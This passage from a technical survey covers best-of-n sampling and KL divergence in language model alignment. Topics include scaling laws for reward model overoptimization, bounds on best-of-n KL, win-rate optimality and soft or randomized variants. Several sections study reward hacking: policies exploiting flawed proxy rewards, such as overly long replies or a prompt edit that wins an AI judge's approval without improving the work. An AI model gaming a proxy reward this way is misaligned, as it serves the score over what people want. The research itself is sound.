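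Larger proxies gave better results. Both constants in the best-of-n curve changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the log of the proxy's parameter count, and β got smaller as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single α fit every proxy size, and only β changed. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score than the smaller policy and gained less, but both scores peaked at nearly the same KL.

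Gao and colleagues linked the two constants to two different ways a proxy fails. If the proxy reward is the true reward plus random noise, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for high noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls, at least when the true reward and the noise are both normally distributed. They saw this effect in α, which was lower than the corresponding slope for the proxy score. They attributed most of the eventual decline, and so most of β, to replies unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary replies that longer is better and then give its highest scores to replies that are far too long.

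Average scores change much more smoothly with n than scores on a single question. Gao and colleagues show the replies that best-of-n selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 it selected the correct answer, "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it selected a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it selected a description of a pothole, whose gold score of 0.55 was higher than the correct answer's. The gold model makes mistakes too, so a rising gold score doesn't prove that people would like the replies better. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their experiment is the gap between labels and what people really want.

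### Why reinforcement learning uses more KL

PPO needed more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to reduce it again through overoptimization. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike. PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher.

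"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the difference in KL between best-of-n and PPO to how each method searches. Best-of-n always draws from the starting policy, so its KL grows like log n, and doubling the number of draws adds at most log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. PPO makes a small change at each step to the policy from the previous step. Without a KL penalty, its KL grew roughly as the square of the number of steps, so doubling the steps roughly quadrupled the KL. This is what one would expect if the policy kept moving in about the same direction.

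Drift unrelated to the reward can also add to the KL. Suppose a trained model opens every letter with "Dear Sir or Madam", which the base model does in one letter out of ten, and the opening has no effect on the score. This change alone adds log 10, or 2.30 nats, about as much as best-of-26 sampling.

Gao and colleagues based their warning against comparing different methods by KL on this contrast between best-of-n and PPO. They ran PPO with mostly default settings, and a different reinforcement learning setup might use less KL. They still considered KL a good scale within a single method because it gave clean curves.

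Gao and colleagues also tested the usual way of keeping KL down, which is to subtract a multiple of it from the reward during training. Stiennon and colleagues had used such a penalty partly to keep summaries similar to those the reward model had seen. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL but did not measurably raise the gold score. Its effect on the gold score was like stopping training early. They therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments, but warned that the result could depend heavily on the training settings.

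The reinforcement learning curve also gives an estimate of what fresh human feedback is worth. Suppose developers retrain the reward model k times and let the policy cover a distance of d/k each time, and suppose that these distances add up and the constants stay the same. The total gold score is then

k · (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)) = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k),

which is β·d·log k more than a single run over the same distance. Gao and colleagues note that this cannot continue for ever larger k, because the curve fails at short distances.

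### Later uses and revisions

Papers soon routinely included values from the formula in their tables. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023) lists a KL divergence of 3.17 nats for best-of-64 sampling and 0.55 nats for a fine-tuned model. The first value comes from the formula, and the second is a measurement from 2,000 sampled texts.

*RePO* (2025) fitted the 2022 curves without KL, because its training method has no reference model to compute KL against. It replaced KL with the average margin by which the model in training favors the better reply in each pair, and it replaced the gold score with how often GPT-4 preferred the model's replies. The curves still fit well, which suggests that the rise and fall is common to many measures of how far training has gone, and that a good fit is weak evidence for KL in particular.

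The most direct revision came in September 2026, when Aouad and colleagues asked how the peak depends on the amount of data used to train the proxy. Gao and colleagues had varied this amount without finding a clean law. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). They drew 8,192 replies for each of 128 test prompts, which allows best-of-n up to a KL divergence of about 8 nats, and still used the 2020 formula to measure optimization.

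They also offer a theoretical reason for the square root of KL. Suppose that rewards under the base are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A standard inequality then limits the average gain in reward from a KL of K to at most

K/t + t·σ²/2, for every positive number t.

The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ·√(2K). No selection rule can gain more than this, so quadrupling the KL doubles the upper bound on the gain.

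The data sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and in this model they carry no information about any others. If a fraction p of replies is relevant to a given prompt, then about 2pM of the compared replies are candidates, and even the best of them is unlikely to be far above average. The two limits together give

gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

A KL budget much above log(pM) therefore has no benefit and risks overoptimization. The useful budget grows only slowly with more data. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) from about 2.5 to 3.6.

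Real reward models generalize to replies outside their training data, which the theory represents only through a single number, p. The rewards in the experiment also weren't quite normal. Even so, the peak gold score followed √(log M) closely. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data for that proxy can't distinguish √(log M) from log M, but √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies. The same pattern held for exponential tilting, and when random noise had flipped about a third of the labels.

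A second reason KL alone does not determine the result is that, even with a single method, the best KL to aim for depends on how much the proxy has learned.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, extends the 2022 warning to other methods, including edits to a model's prompt. Wahi argues that distance from the base cannot rank methods by their risk of exploiting a bad reward, because the risk depends on where the reward's errors are. A proxy that is too high by the same amount everywhere still ranks outcomes correctly, so no amount of best-of-n selection against it lowers the true reward. But if a flaw affects outcomes that the base already produces fairly often, a small shift is enough to exploit it. In one of Wahi's examples, a prompt edit raised an AI judge's approval rate for a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edited prompt had adopted the judge's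 preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects than before.

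## 2024 and 2025: the formula is shown to be an upper bound

In January 2024, Beirami and colleagues proved that log n − (n − 1)/n is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n. For a language model with finitely many replies and n above 1, the true value is always lower. Their paper appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2025.

By then many papers had used the formula as an equality. Beirami and colleagues list OpenAI's 2022 post among the works that do so, although OpenAI had stated the condition that the distribution has no atoms, meaning no single outcome has positive probability. A language model's distribution consists entirely of atoms, so for language models the formula can only be an approximation. The error may be far too small to measure or several times the KL itself, depending mostly on the prompt.

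### The exact probabilities

Write F(y) for the rank of a reply y, and F⁻(y) for the share of the base distribution that scores strictly lower than y. By the same reasoning as for ranks, best-of-n returns something that scores no higher than y with probability F(y)ⁿ, and something strictly lower with probability F⁻(y)ⁿ. If no two replies have the same reward, the difference is the probability of returning y itself:

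P(y) = F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ.

For example, suppose a model has three possible replies, with base probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 from worst to best. Best of 3 returns the worst reply with probability 0.5³ = 0.125, the middle one with probability 0.8³ − 0.5³ = 0.387, and the best one with probability 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The KL divergence from the base distribution is therefore 0.361 nats, while the formula gives 0.432.

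The clearest case in the paper is a fair coin where heads has the higher reward, the two-output model from earlier. Best-of-n returns tails only if all n flips are tails, so

D(P‖B) = log 2 − h(2⁻ⁿ),

where h(x) = −x·log x − (1 − x)·log(1 − x) is the binary entropy, a measure of how uncertain a yes-or-no outcome is. As n grows, the uncertainty disappears and the KL approaches log 2, or 0.693 nats. The formula grows without limit. The last column of this table shows the exact KL for a model with 1,000 equally likely replies.

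| n | Formula | Fair coin | 1,000 equally likely replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 10 | 1.403 | 0.685 | 1.403 |
| 100 | 3.615 | 0.693 | 3.615 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.693 | 5.868 |
| 10,000 | 8.210 | 0.693 | 6.907 |

With ten flips, best-of-n returns heads 1,023 times in 1,024, so more flips barely change the result. The KL has a limit for any base distribution with a finite number of replies. If the top reply has base probability ε, always returning it gives a KL of log(1/ε), and best-of-n approaches this value from below as n grows. With 1,000 equally likely replies, the limit is log 1,000, or 6.908 nats. Beirami and colleagues plotted uniform distributions of several sizes and found that the KL levels off when n is roughly the number of outcomes.

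### Why the formula can only be too high

Best-of-n favors higher ranks, even within the interval of ranks that a single reply occupies. All the points in that interval represent the same reply, so favoring some over others has no effect on what the model returns, but the formula still includes that preference in the KL divergence.

The size of the overcount follows exactly. Let K(y) be the KL, within y's interval, of the best-of-n density relative to a flat one. Then

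log n − (n − 1)/n − D(P‖B) = Σ P(y) · K(y).

KL divergence is never negative, so the formula is never too low. For the coin with n = 2, the tails interval contributes 0.048 nats and the heads interval 0.014, which add up to the difference between the formula's 0.193 and the actual 0.131.

In June 2024, Mroueh reached the same bound by a more general route in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, using the data-processing inequality. By this standard theorem of information theory, processing samples from two distributions in the same way never increases the KL divergence between the distributions. For example, someone who sees only a coarse summary of each sample can't tell the two distributions apart better than someone who sees the samples themselves.

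Mroueh starts from random numbers with an exponential distribution. The KL of the largest of n such numbers relative to a single one is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. An increasing function can turn an exponential number into a reward with the same distribution as the rewards of base replies. Because the function preserves order, it turns the largest of n exponential numbers into the reward of best-of-n. The last step turns the reward back into a reply, chosen at random if several replies share that reward. Applying the same steps to both distributions cannot increase the KL between them, so the KL of best-of-n relative to base replies is at most log n − (n − 1)/n.

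Beirami and colleagues had assumed a finite number of replies and a different reward for each. Mroueh calls the assumption of unique rewards unrealistic. The data-processing proof needs neither assumption, so it also covers continuous outputs such as images. The bound is exact when no step loses information, and Mroueh shows this for infinitely many outputs with unique, continuously distributed rewards. Even there, the rewards don't need to be unique. Because the reward is a function of the output, the data-processing inequality also applies in the other direction, and the KL can fall below the bound only if some reward value has positive probability.

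The same argument limits the other Rényi divergences. For order α, the bound on best-of-n is

D_α(P‖B) ≤ 1/(α − 1) · log( n^α / (α(n − 1) + 1) ).

Mroueh's bound on the Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL formula as α goes to 1 and log n as α goes to infinity. For n = 10, the bound is 1.40 nats at order 1, 1.66 at order 2 and 2.30 at order infinity. Mroueh also bounds the total variation distance, the largest change in the probability of any event. For best-of-10, this distance is at most 0.70.

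The data-processing step works for any rule that selects by rank, not only best-of-n, so the KL computed without atoms is an upper bound on the KL with them. For the quantilizer, that bound is log(1/q), and the KL falls below it when the cutoff splits an atom.

### How large the gap can be

The gap between the formula and the true KL is small if replies rarely repeat. Beirami and colleagues prove that, when rewards are unique,

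gap ≤ 2n(n − 1) · exp(−H₂),

where H₂ is the Rényi entropy of order two of the base distribution. The exponential has a simple meaning: it equals Σ B(y)², the probability that two independent draws give the same reply. Since n draws contain n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the bound is four times the expected number of matching pairs. If two draws match once in a million times, for instance, the formula for best of 100 is at most 0.02 nats too high, out of 3.62.

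As a rule of thumb, the formula is accurate when the n draws are almost always all different and have different rewards. This can be checked without computing a probability.

The rule is cautious, however. With 1,000 equally likely replies and n = 100, we expect about five matching pairs, and the bound allows a gap of up to 19.8 nats, far more than the formula's value. The true gap is about 0.0004 nats, because repeats among the losing draws have little effect. The gap depends mainly on n times the base probability of the reply that best-of-n returns, which is roughly the expected number of draws that are copies of the winner. According to Beirami and colleagues, the gap is small when this product is far below 1 and may be large when it is far above 1.

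For the case of many copies they prove a lower bound. With ε for the base probability of the top reply,

gap ≥ (1 − exp(−nε)) · log(nε) − 1.

When nε is large, this bound is close to log(nε) − 1. The ceiling implies the same gap, because the formula is then about log n − 1 and the true KL is about log(1/ε). For ten flips of the coin, the bound guarantees a gap of at least 0.60 nats, and the actual gap is 0.72.

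The top output's probability can be misleading when n is too small for that output to turn up often. In one of the paper's examples, a model has five possible outputs. The best has probability 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. At n = 100, best-of-n nearly always returns the second-best output, and the KL is about 1.41 nats, close to log 4. The formula gives 3.62, although nε for the top output is only 0.01. The KL stays near log 4 until n is large enough for the top output to turn up, at around 10,000 draws, and then climbs toward log 10,000, or 9.21 nats. In another example, with 200 outputs, the top three have probabilities of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. The KL there rises in steps, levelling off until n is large enough for the next rarer output to turn up.

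### Long answers, short answers and tied rewards

Long open-ended answers almost never repeat word for word. If a model writes 100 words and has only two equally likely choices for each, every answer has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Even at n = 60,000, the formula would be wrong by less than 10⁻²⁰ nats.

If a model answers "What is the capital of France?" with the same one-line reply 70% of the time, and that reply has the highest reward, the KL divergence can't exceed log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats, however large n is. The formula gives 2.05 nats for best of 20.

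That question was one of four prompts that Beirami and colleagues tried on Gemma 2, an open Google model with 9 billion parameters. The others asked the model to turn a sentence into a yes/no question, describe what a computer motherboard does, and give three tips for staying healthy. The reward was the model's own probability of giving a reply in the first run and brevity in the second. The formula was already clearly too high at n ≈ 20 on the two prompts with the least varied replies.

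The test shows that the problem occurs in a real model, but not how common it is. Beirami and colleagues picked the prompts by hand, and both rewards favor replies that a model tends to repeat. With a reward that favored unusual replies, the formula would stay accurate up to a larger n on the same prompts.

Tied rewards can cause a large gap even if every text is different. In the earlier math example, the reward is pass-or-fail and the model answers correctly 30% of the time. Best of 64 almost certainly returns a correct answer, without changing the relative probabilities of the correct answers. The KL is log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats, while the formula gives 3.17. The 2024 bound on the gap does not apply because it assumes unique rewards. With a pass-or-fail reward, one should count repeated rewards instead of repeated texts.

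### Estimating the KL from the winning reply

A language model can compute the probability of any reply it writes, so Beirami and colleagues looked for an estimate of the KL that uses only ε, now standing for the base probability of the reply that best-of-n returned. A simple option starts from the fact that best-of-n can't return a reply that none of the draws produced. The probability of returning a reply is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, the chance of drawing it at least once. This suggests

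log( (1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε ).

On average this is never below the true KL, but for rare replies it is close to log n, the naive guess from earlier, which is almost one nat too high.

Their preferred estimator avoids this. It treats the returned reply as the best one possible and everything below it as free of atoms. With s = (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance of never drawing the reply, it is

(1 − s) · log((1 − s)/ε) + s · ( log n + (n − 1) · log(1 − ε) − (n − 1)/n ).

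For very rare replies this reduces to log n − (n − 1)/n, and for common replies to log(1/ε). It never exceeds the original formula. For ten flips of the coin it gives 0.687 nats, while the true value is 0.685. On the Gemma prompts with little variety, it stayed very close to a tighter upper bound that the paper proves, which uses the probability of the best possible reply.

A single estimate can still be far off. For the five-output model at n = 1,000, about 90% of runs return the second-best output and give an estimate of 1.39 nats. The other 10% return the rare best output and give an estimate of 5.91 nats. The average estimate is 1.82 nats, which is almost exactly right.

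Beirami and colleagues conjecture that the estimator's average is never below the true KL. No later paper seems to have settled this, but a proof follows from the exact expression for the gap. The true KL equals the formula minus the average of K(y). For each reply, the estimator instead subtracts (1 − s) times the value K would have if the reply's interval were at the top of the rank scale. Moving an interval of fixed length down the scale makes uⁿ⁻¹ rise by a larger factor across it, so the density inside is further from flat and K is larger. K is therefore smallest at the top, and multiplying it by 1 − s only makes it smaller. So the estimator never subtracts more than K(y), and its average is at least the true KL.

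### What changes for published curves

Plots of reward against KL that use the formula may place best-of-n too far to the right. Beirami and colleagues call such curves conservative, because best-of-n reaches the same reward with no more KL than the plot shows, and perhaps with much less. Their examples include the work of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

Comparisons with reinforcement learning were therefore slightly biased against best-of-n. Researchers estimate a trained policy's KL from samples, but they had been using an upper bound for best-of-n. In the WebGPT results, best of 64 already gained more per nat than reinforcement learning, and correcting its KL of 3.17 nats could only increase that lead.

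The correction to a published curve depends on the mix of prompts, because the reported KL is an average over them. Suppose half the prompts ask for simple facts, such as the capital of France, and have a KL of 0.36 nats at n = 64, while the other half are open-ended and have a KL of 3.17 nats. The true average is 1.77 nats, a little over half of what the formula gives. If all the prompts ask for long answers and the reward rarely ties, the error in the published curve is too small to see on the plot.

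The formula is conservative only about the efficiency of best-of-n. When it is used to set a KL budget for another method, its overestimate makes the budget too loose. For example, if a plot shows the true reward peaking at 6 nats but the real KL there was 4 nats, a budget of 6 nats allows more drift than best-of-n needed to reach the peak.

### Blockwise, randomized and soft variants

The formula is still useful as a bound, and several variants of best-of-n have bounds built on it or close to it. In blockwise best-of-n, the model draws n continuations of a fixed length, keeps the one with the highest reward, and continues from there. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL is at most the average number of blocks times (log n − (n − 1)/n). With n = 4, a reply of 100 tokens (the word pieces that a model writes one at a time) in blocks of 20 has a KL of at most 5 × 0.636 = 3.18 nats. Best of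 64 on whole replies has nearly the same bound, but the model must write 6,400 tokens instead of 400.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies Best-of-Poisson, which makes the number of draws random: one plus a Poisson random number with mean μ. Without atoms, its KL is

log(μ + 1) − 1 + e^(−μ−1) · (Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1)) / μ,

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard special function. With an average of ten draws (μ = 9) this gives 1.32 nats, slightly less than the 1.40 for exactly ten draws. Best-of-Poisson also selects by rank, so when there are atoms its formula is an upper bound too.

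Soft best-of-n draws n replies, as best-of-n does, but picks one at random with weights proportional to exp(β · reward). At β = 0 the result is an ordinary base draw, and as β goes to infinity the method becomes best-of-n. If n goes to infinity with β fixed, the output distribution approaches the exponentially tilted base distribution. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the KL of the tilted distribution relative to soft best-of-n is at most sinh²(β/2)/n. For β = 2 this bound is 1.38/n, or about 0.014 nats at n = 100.

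Unlike best-of-n, the soft version depends on the size of the rewards and not just on their order, so a formula in n alone can't describe its distance from the base. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that for rewards between 0 and 1

D(P‖B) ≤ log( n / (1 + (n − 1) · e^(−β)) ).

This bound is exact at β = 0, where both it and the KL divergence are zero. As β goes to infinity, the bound becomes log n, which the paper acknowledges is looser than the 2024 bound.

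The bound can also be very loose in between. If the rewards of base replies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with β = 2 and n = 10, the bound is 1.51 nats, which is more than the 1.40 for ordinary best of 10. The tilted distribution with the same β has a KL of only 0.15 nats. In *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (October 2026), Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis proved that the KL of soft best-of-n from the base never exceeds that of the tilted distribution with the same β. So if the tilted distribution's KL is finite, choosing β limits the KL of soft best-of-n for every n.

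Phan and colleagues also give an upper bound that is easy to estimate from samples. For each batch of n draws, compute the normalized weights λ₁ to λₙ and take

log n − H(λ),

where H(λ) = −Σ λᵢ · log λᵢ is the entropy of the weights. If one draw has nearly all the weight, the result is close to log n, and if all the draws have equal weight, it is zero. The average over many batches is at least the KL of soft best-of-n. It also exceeds the KL of the tilted distribution by less than log 2, and a computer search suggests that the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15 nats. For rewards between 0 and 1, it is never above the bound from Aminian and colleagues.

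To test this, Phan and colleagues used a base with only eight outcomes, so they could compute the KL of soft best-of-n exactly. They kept the base and the range of rewards fixed and changed which outcomes had high rewards. The KL was small when those outcomes were common under the base and much larger when they were rare. The estimate was close to the exact value in all cases. The bound of Aminian and colleagues did not change, because it depends only on n, β and the range of rewards.

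The entropy estimate also gives a simple upper bound on the KL of ordinary best-of-n. When β is very large, the top-scoring draws share all the weight equally, so if k of the n draws tie for the highest reward, the estimate is log(n/k). The bound is the average of this estimate, which can be computed by counting ties, without knowing any probabilities. For ten flips of the coin, the average is 0.750 nats, while the true KL is 0.685 and the formula gives 1.403. When ties are rare, the average is close to log n, so the formula gives a tighter bound.

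## 2024 to 2026: how close best-of-n comes to the best use of a KL budget

The KL of best-of-n measures how far it moves the base distribution, but not how much it gains. Exponential tilting is the benchmark for that gain. A short calculation shows why no other rule can gain more at the same KL.

Write T for the base distribution tilted by a reward r with constant β, so T(x) = B(x) · exp(β·r(x)) / Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Putting T into the definition of KL gives, for any distribution P,

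D(P‖T) = D(P‖B) − β·E_P[r] + log Z.

If P and T are equally far from the base, subtracting the same equation with T in place of P leaves

D(P‖T) = β · (E_T[r] − E_P[r]).

The left side is never negative, so no rule with the same KL has a higher mean reward than T. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) point out in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that the equation also implies that a rule that almost matches the tilt's mean reward, without using more KL, must be almost the same distribution as the tilt.

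The best rule depends on what we average. For a given KL budget, tilting the raw reward gives the highest mean reward, and tilting the rank gives the highest mean rank. When there are no atoms, the mean rank is also the win rate, because an outcome at rank u beats a base draw with probability u.

### Best-of-n is itself a tilt

We can write the probability ratio of best-of-n as

n·uⁿ⁻¹ = n · exp( (n − 1) · log u ).

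Best-of-n is an exponential tilt with log rank as the reward and n − 1 as the constant, so it has the highest mean log rank of any rule with the same KL.

Few people want to maximize log rank for its own sake, but near the top of the ranking, log u is almost equal to u − 1. At u = 0.95, for example, they are −0.051 and −0.050. When n is large, best-of-n nearly always returns something near the top, so tilting by log rank is almost the same as tilting by rank. The two tilts differ at the bottom, where log rank goes to minus infinity, so best-of-n avoids the worst outcomes more strictly than is needed to maximize win rate alone.

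For some rewards, best-of-n is also exactly the tilt of the raw reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that this happens only if the reward equals a constant plus a positive multiple of log rank. Such rewards have a ceiling, and outcomes' shortfalls from it are exponentially distributed. If letters can score at most 100 points and their shortfalls follow this distribution with a mean of 20 points, best-of-n is the tilt with β = (n − 1)/20. With d equally likely outcomes and the same kind of reward, the match is only approximate, but for n of at least 4 the KL between the two distributions is only about n/(8(n − 2)d²).

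### The win rate of best-of-n

Without atoms, the win rate of best-of-n against a single draw from the base is n/(n + 1). The n samples and the opposing draw all come independently from the base, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the highest. Best-of-n loses only if the opposing draw is the highest, which has probability 1/(n + 1).

Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate is at most n/(n + 1) when ties are possible. The counting argument extends to this case. Suppose k ≥ 2 of the n + 1 draws tie for the highest reward and the opponent's draw is one of them. Breaking the tie at random would give the opponent a win with probability 1/k, but the definition of win rate gives it half a win, which is at least as much. The opponent's win rate is therefore at least the 1/(n + 1) it would get from random tie-breaking.

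The loss from ties is small when replies rarely repeat. If different replies always have different rewards, this loss is at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two base draws match. If that probability is one in a million, best of 100 has a win rate within 0.00005 of 0.990. As n grows, the win rate approaches 1 − ε/2, where ε is the base probability of the highest-reward reply, so for the fair coin it approaches 75%.

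### Within one percentage point of the optimum

Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, compared best-of-n with the tilted rank. Without atoms, tilting the rank with constant c gives

win rate = ((c − 1)·eᶜ + 1) / (c·(eᶜ − 1)),

KL = c · (win rate) − log((eᶜ − 1)/c).

With c = 10, the tilt has a win rate of 0.9000 and a KL of 1.303 nats. If n can be fractional, best-of-n has the same KL at n ≈ 8.95, where its win rate is 0.8995. By the equation above, the two distributions differ by 10 × 0.0006, or about 0.006 nats. The tilt has a maximum ratio of 10, compared with 8.95 for best-of-n, and leaves slightly more probability at the bottom of the ranking.

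| n | KL (nats) | Win rate of best-of-n | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 66.67% | 67.59% |
| 4 | 0.636 | 80.00% | 80.40% |
| 10 | 1.403 | 90.91% | 90.95% |
| 100 | 3.615 | 99.01% | 99.01% |

Gui and colleagues found that the gap in win rate between best-of-n and the best policy with the same KL divergence is largest at n = 2, where it is still under one percentage point. For large n it shrinks roughly as 1/(2n³). Someone who cares only about win rate and KL therefore has almost nothing to gain from replacing best-of-n with another rule.

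KL may still be a poor measure of what people want to preserve. Gui and colleagues also fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best of 8 and compared it with standard methods of training on preference pairs. At similar win rates, the standard methods could nearly double the average length of replies, and the estimated KL did not reflect these changes. A reward model judged the replies, so the win rates do not directly measure human preferences.

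### A conjectured ceiling that just fails

Gui and colleagues assumed that the base distribution has no atoms, but their optimal curve is still an upper bound on the win rate when it does. Any rule on a base with atoms can be converted to a rule without atoms by spreading each outcome's probability under the rule evenly over its interval of ranks. This changes neither the KL nor the win rate, and no rule without atoms has a higher win rate than the tilted rank at the same KL.

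Beirami and colleagues conjectured a slightly lower ceiling for best-of-n. Without atoms, best-of-n needs a KL of

ℓ(w) = log( w/(1 − w) ) + 1/w − 2

to reach a win rate of w, which is the usual formula with n = w/(1 − w). Atoms reduce both the KL and the win rate. The conjecture is that they never improve the trade-off, so that best-of-n always needs at least ℓ(w).

No published paper seems to have settled the conjecture, but a small example shows that it is false. With ten equally likely outcomes that have different rewards, best of 2 returns the i-th worst with probability (2i − 1)/100, which gives a win rate of 66.5% and a KL of 0.18932 nats. The conjecture requires at least ℓ(0.665), or 0.18942 nats. The violation is only 0.0001 nats, so the conjectured curve is still a good approximation.

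### Long outputs

The results so far concern win rate. Yang and colleagues found that best-of-n also comes close to the tilt of the raw reward for very long outputs, under two strong assumptions. The model must draw each of its m tokens independently from the same distribution, and the reward must be a sum of separate scores for the tokens. They set n = exp(mδ), where δ is the KL budget per token. The mean rewards of best-of-n and the tilt are then asymptotically equal as m grows.

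The intuition is that a long sequence's total reward depends only on how often each token appears. Among sequences with a given high reward, nearly all have the token frequencies that the tilt favors, so best-of-n selects those too. In one illustration with ten-symbol outputs, three possible symbols and a budget of 0.11 nats per symbol, best-of-n with about three draws had average symbol frequencies very close to the tilt's.

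Real language models choose each token based on earlier ones. In October 2026, Balasundaram and Rameshwar extended the result to models where each token depends on a fixed number of preceding tokens, assuming the reward is a sum of local scores. They proved that the KL divergence of best-of-n relative to the tilt, divided by m, goes to zero.

The total KL between best-of-n and the tilted distribution can still grow with m. Under the tilt, the total reward of a long output varies by an amount proportional to √m, while the highest reward among exp(mδ) draws nearly always falls in a narrow band. In the memoryless case, a rough calculation gives a total KL of about ½ log m, which is small compared with the budget of mδ.

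These theorems help explain why best-of-n does well in experiments, but they give little information about any practical n. At 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token reply would need about 22,000 draws, and a 1,000-token reply about 10⁴³. Reward models also score a reply as a whole, so the score need not be a sum of local scores.

Mroueh gives a bound for finite n and bounded rewards, but it can be extremely loose. For rewards spread evenly over an interval and a budget of 1.303 nats, the bound prescribes n = exp(1.303). The upper bound on the divergence between best-of-n and the tilt is then about 144,000 nats, while the actual divergence is 0.41 nats.

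### Why raw reward gives a different verdict

Best-of-n can be far from optimal for the raw reward when there are only a few possible outputs. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an example with three possible replies, which have base probabilities of 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Plain best-of-n stays clearly below the optimal curve until n is about 50.

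At n = 5 the KL is 0.598 nats. This is how the two kinds of tilt compare with best of 5 at that KL:

| Rule | Worst, middle and best reply | Mean reward | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 75%, 20%, 5% | 0.086 | 50.0% |
| Best of 5 | 24%, 54%, 23% | 0.277 | 76.6% |
| Tilted rank | 24%, 53%, 23% | 0.281 | 76.6% |
| Tilted reward | 41%, 18%, 41% | 0.373 | 70.7% |

Best of 5 has essentially the highest possible win rate but achieves only two-thirds of the possible gain in mean reward. This is because the middle reply beats or ties with most base draws, so it ranks nearly as high as the best reply, but its raw reward is much closer to that of the worst. Tilting the reward therefore uses the KL budget to return the best reply more often than best of 5 does, though it also returns the worst reply more often.

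With a continuous reward, how close best-of-n comes to the optimum depends on the shape of the reward distribution under the base. Best-of-10 has a KL of 1.40 nats, and the next table shows its gain in mean reward as a share of the largest gain possible at that KL.

| Distribution of rewards under the base | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| Exponential shortfalls below a ceiling | 100% |
| Even between two limits | 99.9% |
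| Normal | 92% |
| Exponential, with a long upper tail | 71% |

Best-of-n does worst when a few outcomes are far better than the rest, because its choice depends only on how rewards rank, not on how far apart they are. For normally distributed rewards, its gain in mean reward as a share of the largest gain possible at the same KL divergence rises slowly with n, reaching 94% at n = 1,000.

*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n as a tilt of the raw reward, under assumptions it calls strong. The tilt's constant β grows roughly as √(2 log n) divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. For normal rewards, the approximation is more accurate for the mean than for the standard deviation. Tilting a normal distribution leaves its standard deviation unchanged, but the rewards of best-of-100 samples have less than half the original standard deviation.

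Whether to use win rate or expected reward depends on whether the size of a reward means anything. Gui and colleagues argue that the pairwise comparisons behind most reward models determine only the order of the rewards. Any increasing transformation of the rewards would fit the same preferences but could change which rule has the highest mean. Sriraman and Block go further and question whether a true numerical reward exists if people only compare replies. Earlier theory used expected reward and judged best-of-n suboptimal, while they find it optimal for win rate when n is well chosen. They argue that the choice of measure partly explains this difference.

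The argument for win rate is weaker when rewards have natural units, such as money earned or lives saved, because small and large wins should then count differently. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that win rate is unsuitable in such cases. For pass-or-fail rewards, the choice between win rate and mean reward makes no difference, because the two rise together. Best-of-n is then exactly optimal for both, since its only effect is to make passing more likely.

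### Variants that come closer to a tilt

In plain best-of-n, n determines both the number of draws and the strength of selection. Soft best-of-n separates the two. The constant β in its weights sets the target tilt, and n determines how closely the output distribution matches that target. With the right β, soft best-of-n can approach the optimal curve for the raw reward, which plain best-of-n may not reach.

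Approximating the tilt with soft best-of-n can take many more draws than ordinary best-of-n. In the three-reply example, best of 5 has a KL of 0.598 nats from the base, and the tilt with the same KL has β ≈ 3.37. At that β, the paper's bound of sinh²(β/2)/n requires about 680 draws to guarantee that the tilt is within 0.01 nats of soft best-of-n. The paper also proves that this gap cannot in general shrink faster than 1/n. Its bound on mean reward is less demanding. In this example, it guarantees that soft best-of-n achieves at least 88% of the tilt's mean reward with 100 draws.

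*ExpBoN* (2026) replaces the weighted choice with noise. It divides each reward by a constant λ, adds an independent exponential random number, and returns the draw with the highest total. If Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible rewards, then

D(P‖B) ≤ min{ log n, Δ²/(2λ²) }.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and λ = 1, for example, the KL never exceeds 0.5 nats, however large n is.

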